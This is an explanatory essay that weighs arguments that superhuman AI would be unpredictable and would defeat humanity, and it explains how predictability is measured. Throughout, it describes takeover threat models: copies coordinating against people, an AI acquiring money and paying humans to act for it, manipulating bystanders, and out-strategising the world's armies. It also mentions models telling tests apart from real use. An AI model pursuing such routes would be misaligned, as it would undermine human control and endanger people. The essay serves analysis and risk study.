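# Will advanced AI be unpredictable and unbeatable? The arguments, and how predictability is measured

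## The two claims and the kinds of prediction they involve

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Two claims about systems much more capable than humans recur in its literature. The first is that people cannot foresee what such systems will do, and the second is that people could not defeat them in a conflict. Writers often make both claims together, but the claims are distinct and need different evidence.

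The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy states the first claim precisely in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know the objectives. The claim covers only specific actions, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) adds that statistical prediction can still beat chance, though only up to a limit.

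The best-known statement of the second claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their chapter on a conflict with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than humanity collectively, is titled "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* expand on the risks of trying to contain such systems or keep up with them. Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their comparison of the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern military.

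### Neither claim implies the other

Whether something can be predicted is a separate question from whether it can be beaten. For example, a fair die is unpredictable but harmless, while a man with a rifle cannot stop a tank even if it comes down the street at a predictable walking pace.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the advanced AI reference site Arbital, compares two chess players. One is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. The other is an imaginary player called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator finds each player's next move equally hard to predict, but would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

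Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people. In his scenario, a developer builds the first system with human-level skills, then reuses the computing power that went into making it to run copies. By the cost estimates in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to some 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines. No step requires a plan that a human could not have thought of. But the argument requires the copies to coordinate against people, which Karnofsky assumes without argument in that post, and it relies on cost estimates for a machine that did not exist.

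The two claims are still connected. Yudkowsky and Soares count surprise among the reasons humanity would lose. According to Kraus, they expect a superintelligence to find strategies that no human can currently anticipate. But "we'd lose" is itself a prediction about a more capable system, so anyone who holds the second claim has to give up the strongest version of the first, that people can know nothing about minds better than their own. Arbital rejects that version outright, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares. Their online supplement has a page headed *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, and their answer begins, "In some respects, but not in every respect."

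### Models, agents and tests

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and a *large language model* is one that works mainly with text. Developers produce a model by *training* it. According to Kraus, engineers arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, then run fairly simple optimisation algorithms over trillions of words for months to refine the numbers. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. An engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell what behaviour they will produce. This is a large part of why prediction is a problem.

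An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system, with little or no human oversight. A person can ignore a bad answer in a chat window, but an agent's mistake, such as sending the wrong email, may take effect before anyone notices it.

An *evaluation* is any systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities or likely effects. A *benchmark* is a standardised evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score. *Deployment* means putting a system into operation for real users, and *release* means making a trained model available for others to use, study or modify. These definitions follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone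 do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

One source of that gap is the difference between ability and propensity. An *ability* is something a system can do, at some level of competence, under given conditions. A *propensity* is how often it tends to do something in a given setting. For example, a locksmith may be able to open his neighbour's front door but have no propensity to do so. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity, the tendency of a system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

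A capable system can fail because of its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe one that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain gender or age group. It allocates people badly, though it could find the best allocation if those factors were absent. They argue that propensities also need their own mathematics. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success depends on ability θ and difficulty b:

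P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and more ability never lowers that chance. With a propensity, both too little and too much can lower it. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble, an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and only a system with moderate risk aversion picks the $30 gamble, which has the highest average payoff.

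The researchers tested the method on six families of language models, shifting each model's tendencies in both directions on four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of making claims about subjects it doesn't know. Propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and ability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. These results are encouraging, but the researchers used multiple-choice questions that were deliberately easy, so that lack of ability would not interfere. Answering such questions is very different from working as an agent inside a company. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits.

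### Five things one may try to predict

The most demanding kind of prediction is *action prediction*, which means naming the particular move, answer or step before it comes. A card player does this when she guesses which card her opponent will lay, as does a chess player when he guesses the next move of Stockfish, a program much stronger than he is. Often nobody needs a prediction this detailed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a firm that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The firm hopes for original wording, but it wants to know in advance whether the speech will offend anyone and whether it will sell the product.

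*Outcome prediction* means predicting what the actions will lead to. Someone who calls a plumber doesn't know which tools the plumber will use but expects the leak to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Stockfish, which is easy to pick as the winner even though its moves are hard to predict. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident that it will reach its goal. Outcomes can also be harder to predict than actions. When a trading program follows a published rule, each order is easy to predict, but nobody knows whether the program will make money.

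A third target of prediction is whether a system will succeed at a given task. For example, before a trip into the mountains in rain and fog, passengers of a self-driving car may want to know whether it will get them there safely. Its average success rate over all trips is not enough to answer that question. Asking the system is not reliable either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had AI agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

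One can also predict the rate of a behaviour over many uses instead of whether it will occur in a single case. An insurer does not know whose house will burn down this year but has a good idea of how many will. Similarly, a developer may be unable to say which conversation with a chatbot will end in dangerous advice but still be able to estimate how many in a million will. However, a rate belongs to a particular population of uses, and it changes when the users or their questions change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing tests of bias and similar tendencies for this reason, since a single summary score is sensitive to the mixture of situations in the test.

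The last kind of prediction is about the abilities of a model that nobody has built yet. It is like estimating a car's top speed from drawings. An AI company about to spend a large sum on training would like to know how accurate the finished model will be, but it has no system to observe, only the planned amounts of computing power, data and model parameters. Bengio and colleagues use the term *emergent capabilities* for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

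Failure at one of these kinds of prediction is little evidence of failure at the others. Yampolskiy's impossibility claim is about predicting an AI's next action, while the claim that humanity would lose is a prediction about the outcome. Someone deciding whether a model is fit for release mostly needs to predict whether it will succeed at particular tasks and how often it will behave badly, and neither claim is directly about those.

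### Unpredictable to whom?

Whether a system is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it. A club player can't reliably predict Stockfish's moves, but someone with a second copy of the program, the same settings and no random variation between runs can let the copy play first and read off the move. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines predictability relative to a set of predictors with fixed amounts of computing power, data and time.

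Prediction depends on the observer's information as much as on their tools. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer who has seen only an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new setting. Its example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The observer has a complete record of each patient's blood pressure and result, in which B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. The observer must then predict which treatment the AI would choose if a hospital used it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level.

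Bellot and colleagues give two accounts of how the treatments work, either of which the AI might have learned. Both reproduce the record exactly. Under the first account, B would work in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%, so the AI would choose B. Under the second, A would work in 80% and B in 40%, so it would choose A. More data of the same kind would not help the observer predict the choice, but being able to read the AI's account from its weights would.

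Sometimes the observer can still predict something about the agent's decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable when the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable when only one decision remains. Roughly, the more often the new condition occurred in the record, the more likely it is that the observer can rule out a decision. The proofs assume that the agent always picks the decision it rates best and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions were correct in the original setting. Both assumptions may be false for real systems.

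The other constraint is how far ahead one tries to predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *The Power of Intelligence* that weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than historical averages for the same place. They argue that part of this limit would apply to any predictor, because no measurement is perfectly precise and chaotic systems magnify small errors exponentially. That would include a superintelligence planning a war, which would have to predict people's behavior, among other things.

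### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people could not foresee the actions of a much more capable system and would certainly lose to it. Yampolskiy defends the first of these claims. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, hold that there are limits to what even unlimited intelligence could do in the world. Kraus considers the question open and adds that intelligence is not the same as power. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others, argues that predictability can be measured and that developers should put it ahead of performance.

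Zhou and colleagues concede, citing Yampolskiy, that anticipating a system's full behaviour may be neither necessary nor practical. They assume that correctness and safety can stay predictable even where the individual steps are not. Whether this remains true as models improve depends partly on whether their behaviour becomes more erratic or more regular.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Heninger and Johnson mainly about how much an advantage in skill helps outside board games. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because the same reasoning applied to humans would show that they cannot carry out plans either.

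Two further disagreements are about forecasting in practice. One is whether developers can predict what the next model will be able to do. The other is whether tests before release predict how a model will behave afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that predicting behaviour from tests has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

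## The case that a more capable system cannot be foreseen and would win

The claim that a more capable system cannot be foreseen goes back to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University. He recalled trying to write a story about a character with far more than human intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to make up everything a character says and does, so the character can't be cleverer than the author. Novelists can partly get around this by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in a second.

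Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, extends the difficulty to the real future. In a version titled *Technological Singularity*, he describes writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology might actually do, hitting "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future.

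Taken literally, Vinge's metaphor of a wall means that nothing beyond it can be predicted. Yampolskiy quotes two people who doubted this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing ones would behave in some respects as economists expect rational agents to. He also thought that anyone who knew the values of its makers could say roughly what the world would eventually look like. Michael Nielsen argued that people can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. Both predicted results or limits, and neither claimed to know what a superintelligence would do at a particular moment. The version of Vinge's idea that AI safety researchers use today is about predicting particular actions.

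### Uncertain moves and a certain result

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If a club chess player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted. Since she doesn't play that well, she can't predict all its moves.

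The words "in any position" matter because a weaker player can still predict some moves. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal reply, a beginner can name the move. A player could also foresee nine moves out of ten and lose because of the tenth. The principle therefore implies that a weaker mind will mispredict some move that matters, but not how often it will guess right.

The principle also applies to anyone who builds a more capable agent, including an AI system that designs its own successor. Whoever approves the design must do so without knowing exactly what the new agent will observe, think or do.

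Information theory has a unit, the bit, for comparing uncertainty about a move with uncertainty about a result. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty H is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the program has 30 legal moves and its opponent considers them all equally likely. Then her uncertainty about the next move is H = log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, almost as much as for five coin tosses. If she puts her chance of defeat at 99% and the chance of any other result at 1%, her uncertainty about the result is H = −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or about 0.08 bits. She is about sixty times as uncertain about the next move as about the result. If she were equally unsure about each of the program's next 40 moves, her uncertainty about the moves would add up to about 196 bits, while her uncertainty about the result would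 still be 0.08 bits.

This can seem paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains in a footnote that the rules of chess fix what follows from each sequence of moves, but nobody can see all those consequences, not even Stockfish. The player's probabilities for single moves therefore leave out her belief that her opponent knows more of the consequences than she does. Because of that belief, if Deep Blue plays a move that she thought was poor, she should suspect that it is better than it looked. But if the same move comes from RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from her own probabilities, she should expect to win sooner.

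Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives an example from outside games. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

The figure of 0.08 bits measures how sure the player is, though, not whether she is right. Someone who wrongly put her chance of losing to a coin-flipping program at 99% would get the same figure. In chess, confidence in a strong program comes from a long record of games. Deep Blue's programmers had another source, because they knew how it searched possible continuations and that it chose between them to win. A superintelligence has no record, and engineers cannot read a modern model's aims from its weights, so anyone who is 99% sure that it would win must get that confidence from an argument.

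### Domains whose possibilities nobody can list

A chess player can list the legal moves even if she can't tell which is best, but in most of life nobody could list all the options. *Rich domain*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule out that an event will happen or that someone could reach a goal. Its examples, from least to most rich, are tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games, then real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world.

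Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why a real game of tic-tac-toe ranks above Go. Under the formal rules, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But the game stops being simple if a program can get onto the Internet, because it might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the person in the face. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* notes that a chess player can similarly annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or switch pieces while nobody is looking. The article's working claim, more modest than its title, is that readers should assume at least a one-in-three probability that people could not anticipate a superintelligence's options, unless those options were about as narrow as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs.

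More intelligence doesn't help with every hard problem. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a problem is rich only if additional computing power keeps producing better solutions. Opening a lock with a random ten-digit code is not a rich problem. If they can only try codes, a genius and a dullard have the same chance of opening it, because a near miss gives no sign of being close. The genius does better only if he can do something else, such as talk to the owner.

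An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot imagine or search through everything it might do there. Vinge's principle gives one reason to expect this, since an agent that outperforms people in a rich domain must sometimes choose actions they would not have chosen. However, a system less competent than people can also surprise them by searching among possibilities they tend to overlook. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI programs fit this description. A surprise is therefore weak evidence that the system is smarter than the person it surprised.

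*Strong* uncontainability means that people would not recognise the agent's solution even if they saw it in advance. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of cooling a house. Someone from the tenth century might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. The same person would have no reason to expect an air conditioner to work, even after seeing its exact blueprint, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

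The entry also gives arguments for and against strong uncontainability. In favour, human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and earlier ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the limits of what people in the twentieth could do, and there is reason to doubt that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of nature. Against it, some domains seem well understood. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations is also weak evidence against some spectacular technologies, such as faster-than-light travel. Strong uncontainability also can't hold in every domain, since nobody can beat a competent player at pen-and-paper tic-tac-toe.

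Even where the argument holds, it shows only that people can't rule out defeat. If they don't know an opponent's options, they can't set a low limit on what it might achieve. A tenth-century doctor could not have ruled out that twentieth-century medicine would cure the common cold, but it didn't. To conclude that people would lose, one also needs reasons to think that winning strategies exist and that the system would find them.

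*Advanced agent properties* asserts that strongly superhuman ability could make up for a great material disadvantage. Its examples are a Go program that beats the best human player despite giving him two extra stones, an AI that turns $1,000 into control of the stock market in a month, and one that defeats the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. Go players can test the first example, but the article provides no calculation for the other two.

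### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict its decisions.

The reasoning is the same as for the club player and Deep Blue, and it has the same limits. A person could match the superintelligence only by foreseeing all its decisions, or at least all that matter, so Yampolskiy's proof doesn't rule out foreseeing some of them, perhaps most. Elsewhere in the paper he words the conclusion more carefully, writing that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict "all decisions" of a higher one.

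The inference from making the same decisions to being as smart is also weaker than it looks. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations by hand. In principle she could, although it would take impossibly long, and she would find the right move without understanding chess any better. Someone who runs a second copy of the program gets the same answer in seconds. Neither person has become as good at chess as Deep Blue in any ordinary sense. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this because it covers only prediction "without machine aid", and Yampolskiy's proof needs the same restriction.

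Predicting a real superintelligence by running a copy of it would be difficult in practice. The copy would need the same inputs and the same random choices as the original, and it would be just as dangerous. These difficulties don't make prediction logically impossible, and people might reduce them with simulated surroundings or restricted connections.

The proof also does not rule out predicting results or rates. A person who knew that a system declined one request in fifty could not use that fact to make the system's decisions herself, so her knowing it would not contradict the proof. Yampolskiy allows for statistical prediction and agrees that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details nobody can compute by a shortcut. They found that they could still predict the large-scale behaviour from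 a description that ignored the small-scale detail.

Yampolskiy proposes measuring the remaining unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the observer, but he gives no measurements to support this. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer. The first claim follows if "100%" means certainty about every action. He doesn't say how much safer people can make it, which a developer would want to know.

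### Why Rice's theorem does not settle a particular case

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. "Never harms a human" looks like such a property. If it is, no single procedure can tell for every program whether it is safe, but it may still be possible to verify that a particular AI system is.

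In an essay for an AI contest run by Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general method can tell safe AI systems from unsafe ones. The argument uses the example of an AI that passes its input to another program, waits, and starts hurting people if that program ever stops running. Knowing whether this AI is safe requires knowing whether the other program will stop, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem established that no general method can answer that for all programs.

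Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning applies to pocket calculators. One can write a program that behaves like a calculator only if some other program stops, so no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they only have to check the program they wrote, and they can write it in a form that is easy to check. Rice's theorem allows a test that works on one system, or on a whole class of systems, but fails on others. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden made this reply to Alfonseca and colleagues.

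Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the theorem has some force. A highly intelligent system could probably carry out any computation, as language models with external memory already can, so they hold that engineers must show that the problem doesn't apply to their systems. That burden of proof is reasonable, but their argument doesn't show that engineers can't meet it. A laptop can also run any program, yet its owner knows what its calculator will display. Current AI models pose a more ordinary problem because their weights aren't written in a form that people can check.

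The two then try to prove that no fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a particular AI would decide to do harm. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If such a procedure existed, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

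They acknowledge that the assumption rests on intuition, and that the argument fails if the procedure only has to give probabilities. People regularly predict their own decisions fairly well. For example, a person may be quite sure that she won't have ice cream for dinner without having thought about it. The two respond that, with human survival at stake, a probability is not good enough unless its margin of error can be proved, and that no methods exist for doing this for the systems in question. This reply shifts the argument from whether prediction is possible to how good a prediction must be before anyone relies on it.

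### The system's goal

Predicting that a chess program will win requires knowing that it is trying to win, which the rules of the game more or less guarantee. An AI system outside a game has no such rules, and the prediction that it will get what it wants is of little use to someone who does not know what that is.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider several ways to find out a system's goal. If the goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do, one has to predict its behaviour before one can state the goal. If the goal is something the system learned in training, it may differ from the intended one. They imagine a robot that is trained to find a red square in a maze but learns to prefer red ground. When it is released into the world with red paint, it starts painting the ground. Engineers could avoid both problems by writing the goal directly into the system, but nobody knows how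 to do that with the methods that produce today's most capable models.

Some predictions about a system can be made without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. *Instrumental convergence* is the general idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things as means to those goals, such as energy and other resources. The forecast that humanity would lose depends on this idea, because it lets someone expect a conflict without knowing what the system would do after winning.

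### Yudkowsky and Soares on why "we'd lose"

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". They think predicting that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is an easy call, but predicting how it would do so is a hard one.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with training. Developers reward a model for what it does and have no direct way to give it a motive. Natural selection worked on humans in a similar way. Ancestors who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but they passed on a taste for sweetness rather than for energy itself, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a trained AI would likewise end up with preferences that fit its training but produce strange results once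 it had more power.

A superintelligence could come into conflict with people without hating them. Most people wish orangutans well, but humans still destroy their habitat because they want the land. A superintelligence with a use for the Earth's resources could treat people the same way, and conflict would follow if people resisted.

The chapter *We'd Lose* also responds to the objection that a program stuck inside a computer can't hurt anyone. It argues that computers are already connected to people and machines, and that an AI with money could pay people to act for it. As an early sign, the book cites a language model with an account on the social network X, @Truth_Terminal. The model posted requests to its audience for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The example shows that people will give money to a program, but it has little bearing on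 whether a program could win a war.

The AI's expected advantages in the conflict are better strategy and physical differences from people. Its strategy may draw on science that people don't have, just as people in the tenth century didn't have the science behind the air conditioner. According to Kraus, the book notes that switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also hold more in memory and copy itself in minutes.

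The two kinds of advantage are independent, so someone who doubts that a superintelligence would discover unknown physics can still accept that it would think fast and make copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in their fictional takeover story, which is meant to show that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could multiply at once, pursue one goal in all its copies and work without rest. The story describes one imaginable route and is not evidence of how likely that route is. In the supplement's list of objections to the chapter, they give a one-word answer, "No," to the question of whether people could exploit some critical weakness in the AI.

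### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky sets aside what he calls the standard argument, in which an AI gains enormous abilities by improving itself, and relies on the sheer number of human-level copies. His figure of several hundred million comes from a short calculation. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ basic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

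10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the compute needed to train the system to the compute needed to run a copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate and the same training figure, he would have got 30 million copies instead of 300 million. But he also chose a low training figure, because he wanted a scenario in which AI arrives early, around 2036, and he notes that the report's central assumptions together would give a larger population than his. He treats 300 million as a starting point because the copies could also research how to run more copies on the same machines.

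To illustrate the danger, he asks readers to imagine highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth, trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet. Most people would take that threat seriously, even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth. He grants that people could hinder the AIs by switching off servers, but doubts that this would be enough against such a large population.

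Karnofsky argues that AI systems held by many companies and governments would not keep each other in check if the systems shared goals that people don't and were willing to cooperate with each other. The contest would then be between all AIs and all humans, whoever owned the AIs. He also expects some warning signs before an attack but doubts that people would act on them in time. He observes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together and win.

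Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would be easy to run many instances of an AI, but they think the number matters less. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, another page of their supplement, they estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's model GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, roughly 1/1,500 of Karnofsky's 300 million. They give little weight to comparisons with a human population because they don't expect an instance of an AI to be much like a person. They think a sufficiently capable system would not need a civilisation of its own, since it could use the computers, factories and laboratories that people have already built.

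### What each argument has to assume

The two arguments share some premises and differ in others.

| Premise | Yudkowsky and Soares | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has stable goals opposed to ours | They argue for this from the way training works | He assumes it for the sake of argument |
| Its level of ability | Far above any human, or at least that of a fast-thinking genius | About that of a skilled person working remotely |
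| Cleverness brings power outside games | Essential | Needed only to the extent that it holds for skilled people |
| Running a copy costs far less than training | Helpful | Essential |
| Many copies cooperate | Helpful | Essential |
| It can gain control of money, machines and people | Essential | Essential |
| No comparably strong AI systems defend humanity | Essential | Essential |

Vinge's principle is not in the table, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't use it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, unforeseeable strategies make defeat more likely, but the principle doesn't imply that such strategies would succeed. That depends on whether cleverness brings power outside games. Outside games, opponents don't start with equal resources, and the stronger thinker may have fewer.

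Neither argument works without the premise about goals. If a system could defeat humanity but had no lasting aim that conflicted with human interests, there would be no reason to expect a war. The system's goals must be stable as well as opposed to human interests, because a takeover would take many steps and the system would have to want the same thing throughout. Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to share a goal, since 300 million copies with different aims would get in each other's way. He mentions in his post that they could coordinate by email, but being able to communicate would not ensure that they agreed on a goal.

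This premise also means that only a certain kind of unpredictability could support the second claim. Deep Blue's moves are hard to foresee because it pursues one aim better than its opponent can. If a future AI were instead unpredictable like RandomBlue, with behaviour that varied from one run to the next, people would have trouble relying on it but less reason to expect it to carry through a long plan against them.

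## The case that intelligence alone does not decide a conflict

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, accepts that a superintelligence would outthink people but doubts that it would beat them. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in his newsletter Understanding AI, he says he thinks chess, their favourite comparison, is a poor model of the world. Chess players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. A general, by contrast, has to guess where the enemy is and may have far fewer troops.

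Chess differs from war in two more ways, and each has been used to argue against the claim that we would lose to advanced AI. A chess program can test a line of play in its own memory, but a new weapon has to work in the physical world. A tournament player also may not consult a second program, while a government under attack could consult as many as it liked.

### Limits to prediction

A player who wins by planning has to foresee roughly where the plan leads, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can foresee. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this limit even to a system with any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics.

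*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a pinball table with three round disks of radius R near the top, arranged in a triangle with gaps of length L between them. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Heninger leaves out friction and the slope of the table, which makes the ball easier to predict than in a real game.

Call b the distance by which the ball's path is off the centre of a disk. The ball then strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. Two launches that differ by a tiny distance db strike at angles that differ by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, so the two paths leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. Once they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives:

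new error ≥ (2L / (R cos θ)) × db ≥ (2L / R) × db

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path strikes a disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Better instruments make only a few more bounces predictable. If the launch were accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the error would reach the size of a disk's radius after about six bounces. Making the launch ten thousand times more precise, down to the width of an atom, would add about six more bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents much further progress, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

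Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant takeover stories. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which an AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in factories that kill everyone. Chaos would make the AI's forecast fail somewhere along that chain. AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could find the perfect words to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, because chaotic activity among neurons can magnify small errors in less than a second.

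But a good pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers, then sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, the essayist Gwern argues that this concession defeats the argument, because being unable to predict the ball doesn't limit the score. He adds that someone who badly needed a high score could open the back of the machine or move the ball with a magnet.

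Gwern argues more broadly that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place because they react faster than the errors can grow. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a capable system asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't depend on unpredictable things.

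Gwern is right about pinball, and the reply also applies to war, where commanders constantly change their plans. But steering requires some means of control. The reactor's controllers already have powerful magnets around the gas, whereas an AI may control very little at the start of a conflict. It would also have to act repeatedly, and each correction would give people another chance to notice. Chaos therefore makes it implausible that a long, secret plan would work without further intervention, but it doesn't prevent a campaign by an opponent that keeps adjusting.

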